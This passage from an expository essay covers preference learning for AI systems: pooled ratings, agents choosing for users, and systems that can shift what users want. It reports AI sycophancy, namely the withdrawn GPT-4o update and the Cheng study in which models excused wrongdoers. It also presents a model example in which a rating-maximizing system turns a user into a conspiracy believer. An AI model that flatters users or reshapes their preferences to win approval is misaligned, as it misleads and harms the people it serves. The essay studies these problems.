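She picks A over each of the other options more often than not, but B has the highest average win rate because she always picks it over C. The fitted scores put B about 0.31 above A, which implies that she picks B over A 58 percent of the time. In the data, she picks A over B 60 percent of the time. If the platform had never asked about C, the scores would have favored A.

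If the two rankings belong to different people, the 60 percent who like A best can get the result they want by pretending to prefer C to B. The averages become 60 percent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences.

Pooling also hides how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose leaving the information out is worth 1 unit to each of the 80 percent who are well off, and including it is worth 10 units to each of the rest. Including it is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80 percent of ratings go against it. If including it were worth only 2 units to the low-income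 students, leaving it out would be better on average, but the ratings would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

Pooling does no harm if hidden context only adds the same kind of random error to every option, because the reward model then ranks options by their average benefit. But time of day and income affect some options differently from others, so they don't meet this condition.

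Maximizing average benefit isn't obviously the right aim either, since it can give a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence. The voting comparison at least shows that an engineer who pools ratings has chosen a rule for settling disagreements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig with pointing out one limit to the comparison. Unlike an election, which has a fixed list of candidates, a chatbot can write an enormous range of answers, and that range changes during training.

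### Ratings that reward flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, behavior that engineers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the sycophancy also included validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

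OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good.

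The company's account shows that users' approval conflicted with experts' judgment and, a few days later, with the company's own. It doesn't show what, if anything, the users who gave a thumbs-up misunderstood. Some may have wanted encouragement and recognized it as such. Others may have taken the praise for an honest assessment, when the model would have praised almost anything. That mistake would be a characterization failure. Researchers could test for it by showing users the same praise for an obviously bad plan, then asking them to rate the original answer again.

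In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They used posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

They then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read a hypothetical conflict and either a flattering or a critical answer. In the other, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI model set up either to affirm their actions or not to. The table shows how the flattered group's average ratings, on seven-point scales, differed from the other group's.

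| | Hypothetical conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Flattered participants also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trained on their ratings would reward answers that left people less willing to apologize.

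The strongest sign that this is characterization failure is that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants may have rated its advice highly because they didn't notice what it had left out. But Cheng and colleagues didn't tell participants what was missing and ask them to rate the answers again, so they can't show that anyone would have changed their mind. The forum's verdict doesn't settle the question either, because whether somebody owes a friend an apology is a moral question, and a participant can disagree with a crowd without misunderstanding anything.

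The ratings also concern only the person giving them. A response that takes a user's side against a friend might leave her better off, at least for an evening, while the friend waits for an apology. A reward model trained on her ratings would not capture the friend's loss even if it measured her welfare perfectly.

### Different questions, later answers and better records

The simplest remedy is to ask raters a different question. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the two combined, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

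| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

What a model learns from ratings depends heavily on the question raters are asked. A model trained on judgments of helpfulness ranks the harmful answer higher more than half the time, while one trained on judgments of harm does no better than chance at identifying the helpful answer. Pooling the two sets of ratings combines them by something like a Borda count, without anyone having decided how much harm a helpful answer may do.

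The last row shows a remedy for cases where nobody recorded which question the rater was answering. The model estimates the range of scores an answer might receive in different hidden contexts, instead of a single score. The engineer then judges each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, so an answer that is very helpful but dangerous does badly because its range is wide. This gives almost every context a veto, as P* does, but the engineer still gets a complete ranking. Using the low score matters because ranking by the same model's average scores put the harmful answer first 32.1 percent of the time.

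An engineer can also use the width of these ranges as a sign that something is missing. In one version of the method, the content of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness ratings, 77 percent when it learned only from harmlessness ratings, and 53 percent when it learned from both. The engineer would know from the drop that raters disagreed for some unrecorded reason, but would have to read the answers to find out what it was.

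Asking raters a different question may do less to stop flattery. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about the quality of the answers, not whether they enjoyed them, and the flattering answers still scored higher. A more specific question, such as whether the answer considered the other person's side, might work better because raters could check the text for this.

Another option is to ask users later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawn update, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after they have finished using a platform. In their model, if satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is valuable but hard to stop watching. A platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. The average excess over that time is p/(1 − p), so it would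 reveal how moreish the content is. They don't recommend minimizing the excess, because it is also zero for people who stay away altogether.

These proposals come from a theoretical paper. A delay helps only if it changes what people know or how they judge. Milli and colleagues describe other researchers' system, which evaluates recommendations by when users come back. That may work for videos that people regret watching, but Cheng's flattered participants were more eager to come back. A participant who rated the chat a month later, after finding out whether her friend was still speaking to her, would have better information than if she rated it as soon as it ended.

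Platforms can also use the difference between quick and careful behavior to correct their rankings. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want, learning which kinds of content they click on more or less than they say they want, and adjusting the ranking for everyone. A platform without such answers could compare two kinds of behavior, such as pausing over a post and commenting on it. Suppose a post by someone outside the user's group scores 1.2 on the algorithm's scale based on pauses and 1.6 based on comments. If haste distorts pauses twice as much as comments, it lowers the pause score by 0.8 and the comment score by 0.4, so the undistorted score is 2.0. The platform would need another source for that two-to-one ratio, because the behavior it observes is consistent with many other ratios. Agan and colleagues propose both corrections but report no test of either.

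For the user who likes A at night and B in the morning, the platform could record the time of each choice and fit separate scores for night and morning. The share of data collected at night would then not affect either set of scores. If the platform's aim is to give her what she would choose at the time, it could recommend A at night and B in the morning. If she seems to regret her choices at night, it could ask her which set of scores to use, but it would have to decide when to ask, because her answer might also depend on the time of day.

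## AI agents that choose for people and influence their choices

When an AI agent books, buys or orders for a user instead of recommending options she can ignore, a wrong estimate of what she likes can leave her paying for a hotel room she doesn't want. Engineers who then use her purchases to learn what she wants will partly be learning from the agent's earlier guesses. The agent may also decide which options she sees and in what order, which affects the choices she still makes herself.

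*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) describes two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. At current prices the hotel suits both, so both agents have done their job. But the hotel can't learn from the bookings whether its guests would prefer soundproofing or better transport links. The same problem can arise when people book for themselves.

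Gupta had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, choose for made-up customers with explicit preferences. Mini picked the best option 73 percent of the time and Nano 56 percent. Gupta then tried to infer from these picks which of two future improvements the customers would value more. A cautious statistical method settled none of the 18 comparisons for either model, or for a simulated agent that always picked the best option. In a follow-up, the models reported what each customer cared about most, and the method settled three of nine comparisons. A simple program that directly read the customers' stated preferences settled seven. The study involved no real customers, and more data might have settled more comparisons. Still, it is a good reason to record what customers asked for as well as what their agents bought.

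### Separating the agent's preferences from the user's

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks how an analyst could tell whether an agent follows its user's preferences or its own. An agent's "preferences" here are just a stable pattern in what it picks. In the Luce Alignment Model, the probability that the agent picks option x is

P(x) = α · u(x)/Σu(y) + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv(y),

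where u gives the user's weight for each option, v gives the agent's own weight, and the sums run over everything on the menu. Each fraction is a Luce rule. The number α, called compliance, is the probability that the agent follows the user. Alignment is how similar u and v are.

An agent with tastes opposite to the user's still serves her perfectly if α is 1, but even a small fall in α could hurt her a great deal. If u and v are nearly the same, a fall in α hardly matters.

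In a numerical example adapted from Suleymanov, Norma no longer always picks her favorite lunch. She gives the salad, sandwich and soup weights of 3, 2 and 1. Her agent gives them weights of 1, 2 and 3, and α is 1/2.

| | Norma | Agent's own rule | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, from all three lunches | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Sandwich, from all three lunches | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Salad, from salad and sandwich | 3/5 | 1/3 | 7/15 |
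| Sandwich, from salad and sandwich | 2/5 | 2/3 | 8/15 |

Under a single Luce rule, the ratio between two options' probabilities is the same on every menu. Norma picks the salad and the sandwich in a ratio of 3 to 2 on both menus. The agent's ratio is 1 to 1 on the full menu and 7 to 8 on the smaller one, which shows that it is mixing two different rules.

In what Suleymanov calls the laboratory setting, the analyst observes both Norma's choices and the agent's. To find α, he can try different values, subtracting α times Norma's probabilities from the agent's and checking whether the remainder follows a Luce rule. An α of 1/2 fits because the remainder has salad and sandwich in a ratio of 1 to 2 on both menus, while 1/4 fails because the ratio is 0.83 on the full menu and 0.73 on the smaller one. Suleymanov proves that only one value fits whenever the agent's choices differ from the user's,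 and gives a formula for it. The analyst then knows α and, apart from their scale, both sets of weights. If the agent's choices are identical to Norma's, he can't tell whether it shares her preferences or just obeys them.

In the field setting, the analyst observes only the agent's choices. If there are at least four options and the ratios change between menus, he can almost always recover both sets of weights and how often the agent uses each. But he can't tell which set belongs to the user. An agent that follows the user three-quarters of the time produces the same data as one that follows a user with the other set of weights a quarter of the time. To choose between these explanations, he has to assume that the agent follows the user either more or less than half the time.

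### An agent that misreads the menu

An agent can share its user's preferences and still choose badly because it misunderstands her options. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) imagine a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and gets one from a political science journal, because the agent defines economics more broadly than she does. In their model, the agent replaces the menu S with its own interpretation, I(S), and recommends the option it ranks highest in I(S). The user doesn't see I(S) or the agent's ranking.

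Their weakest condition is monotonicity, which requires that I(T) contain everything in I(S) whenever menu T contains everything on menu S. Suppose the agent recommends the soup from a small menu, and the salad from a larger menu that includes everything on the small one. The agent's reading of the small menu included the soup, so its reading of the larger menu did too, and the agent must rank the salad above the soup. Kops and Tsakas prove that the recommendations fit the model exactly when such comparisons never form a cycle. The agent is then consistent given its readings, but several rankings may fit its recommendations, so the user can't be sure that the agent's ranking matches hers, even if every recommendation so far has matched it.

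To check whether the agent's ranking matches her own, the user needs a stronger condition, double monotonicity, under which I(T) contains I(S) only if T contains S. The agent can then misread options only by swapping them one-to-one, so it never mistakes two options for the same one. The user can discover the swaps by offering the options one at a time, and can then work out the agent's whole ranking.

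In this version of their example, the agent ranks the lunches as Norma does, but takes "salad" to mean the sandwich, "sandwich" to mean the soup and "soup" to mean the salad. As before, Norma always picks her favorite.

| Menu | Agent's reading | Recommendation | Norma's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| salad, sandwich | sandwich, soup | sandwich | salad |
| sandwich, soup | soup, salad | salad | sandwich |
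| salad, soup | sandwich, salad | salad | salad |
| salad, sandwich, soup | all three | salad | salad |

The agent's preferences are perfectly aligned with Norma's, yet it recommends her second choice from the first menu and an option that isn't on the second. A further condition, idempotence, rules this out by requiring that the agent's reading of a menu stay the same when the agent reads that reading again, so I(I(S)) = I(S). Together with double monotonicity, this means the agent reads every menu correctly, so its recommendations are always available and satisfy the weak axiom.

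Kops and Tsakas treat the weak axiom as a sufficient test for such an agent, but the user also has to check that the recommendations are on the menu. An agent that recommended soup from every menu, including menus without soup, would never violate the axiom as they state it.

### When the user's own choices conflict

In both models, the standard for the agent is the user's own choices or preferences. In Suleymanov's model, the user's choice probabilities determine u, so if Norma usually takes the yellow box because she has forgotten that it holds pears, a perfectly aligned agent will usually bring her the pears.

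Kops and Tsakas assume that the user has a strict ranking, but Karl doesn't, because his choice between the salad and the sandwich depends on whether soup is available. An agent that copied his choices would violate the weak axiom, so an agent that satisfied it would have to overrule at least one of them. An analyst could instead use P* and require only that the agent never pick an option that P* ranks below another on the menu. The agent could then choose either the salad or the sandwich for Karl, but not the soup when either of the other two is available.

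Conflicting choices can also make a faithful agent look disobedient. Suppose Norma's weights are 3, 2 and 1 when she orders ahead but 1, 2 and 3 at the counter, and she does each half the time. An agent that copied her perfectly would produce the last column of the first lunch table. An analyst who observed Norma only when she ordered ahead would calculate a compliance of 1/2 and blame the agent for a conflict in her own choices. If he observed her in both situations, he would see that her ratios also change between menus, so the model doesn't fit her.

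### How closely agents match their users

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences to an agent better by describing them or by showing it their choices. In an online experiment, 267 American adults each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. The researchers gave a participant's first 13 choices to one agent and the instructions to another, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and compared each agent's picks with the participant's new choices. The agents' picks could determine participants' bonuses, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

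| What the prediction was based on | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude with the person's instructions | 71% |
| Claude with instructions an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| Claude with the person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Claude predicted people's choices about as accurately from two well-chosen lottery choices as it did, on average, from written instructions. But it matched 65 percent of choices without knowing anything about the person, and either kind of information raised that by less than 10 percentage points. A newer AI model might not do much better with the same 13 choices, since the standard economic model did about as well as Claude.

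Both agents did worse for people who made choices like those in the Allais paradox. Each additional reversal of this kind, up to four, was associated with a fall in the match rate of 4.1 points for the agent using instructions and 2.6 points for the agent using past choices. Among participants for whom one agent did better than the other, only 56 percent had chosen the better one to act for them, which was not distinguishable from chance.

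The match rate measures how well an agent predicts a person's choices, which isn't always how well it serves her. If she misread a probability and picked a lottery she didn't want, an agent that picked the other one would have a lower match rate. In another test, Ellis and Huang gave agents both the instructions and the past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Whether an agent follows a user's instructions or her past choices may therefore depend on which company's model she uses.

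Agents can also make people's choices look more alike than they are. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compares people's choices, including movies, with those of agents that had a summary of each person's ChatGPT conversations. Personalizing the agents made their selections more distinctive but less varied. People who made unusual or varied choices were generally no more likely to get unusual or varied ones from their agents. The effects depended on whether the agents had the summary, the person's past choices of the same kind, or both. An engineer who treated the agents' selections as the users' own would underestimate how much people's tastes differ.

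Agents are susceptible to frames too. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) concludes from experiments with shopping agents that their choices are "easily bent by superficial cues". *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports 1,000 trials in each product category, with the products' positions shuffled each time to separate the effect of position from the effect of the products' qualities. An agent that favors whatever is listed first would not protect Joe from the layout of the cafeteria, and could introduce a position bias into the recorded choices of someone who doesn't have one.

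### Changing what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems whose actions can change their users' preferences. In their model, a person's reward function depends on her state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can affect which state comes next. A system trained to increase her satisfaction can do so by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want something easier to provide.

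In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at 100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose he rates being left alone at 0. Over three rounds, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 0. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings will therefore convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

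Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give such a system. The table shows each one applied to Bob over three rounds, assuming he doesn't start as a believer.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's in each round, as he is then | converted | rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | those of Bob as he ends up | converted | ignores his earlier objections |
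| Initial reward | those of Bob as he starts | left alone | would keep him a believer if he started as one |
| Natural shifts | those of Bob as he would have been without the system | left alone | gives up on helping him develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's in each round, but the system may not change how his preferences develop | left alone | may allow the system to do almost nothing |
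| Myopic reward | Bob's in the current round only | left alone | ignores later harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | those of one version of Bob that the designer selects | depends on the version | someone has to decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | those of every version Bob could become | left alone | may allow the system to do nothing |

A system that relies on a person's initial preferences can still influence that person. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that follows his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing poetry, however unhappy he is.

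The last objective, ParetoUD, allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making another version worse off. Like P* when each frame supplies its own ranking, it gives every version of the person a veto. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the condition.

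The same ratings could describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons, which he dreads at first and then loves. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can change our view of whether the influence is desirable. Bernheim's test for mistakes could separate these two cases. Conspiracy theories involve factual claims, so if Bob would stop wanting them once he understood the evidence, an analyst could exclude the ratings he gave while he believed them. But he may not have misunderstood anything about the piano lessons. His ratings from before and after the lessons would then both count, and the test would not resolve the conflict between them.

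### Choices made under a frame the system picked

A system can also steer choices without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose Joe, who takes whichever dessert is in front of him, orders from an app that earns more on cake and always lists it first. He orders cake every time, so P* computed from these orders would rank cake above fruit, but only because the app never listed fruit first.

A choice is evidence of a preference only if the person would have been less likely to make it with a different preference. Suppose 30 percent of the app's customers always order cake, 20 percent always order fruit, and the other 50 percent order whatever is listed first. When the app lists cake first, 80 percent order cake, but fewer than four in ten of them would also have ordered it if fruit had been first. The app's designer determined most of these cake orders, so it is also hard to defend them out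 of respect for the customers' own judgment.

If the app listed fruit first for a randomly selected group, 30 percent of that group would order cake. An analyst using Goldin and Reck's method could then infer that half of all customers choose consistently and that 60 percent of those prefer cake. But the method would fail for a personalized app that arranges each customer's list by what it predicts she will buy, because the frame would depend on how she is likely to choose.

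Random lists wouldn't help with Bob, because once he believes the conspiracy theories, he may ask for them wherever they appear. Ruan (2026) warns in the conceptual paper *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. To detect such changes, researchers could randomly give some people access to the system and compare their later preferences with those of people without access. This would show what the system changed, but not whether Bob was better off before or after the change.
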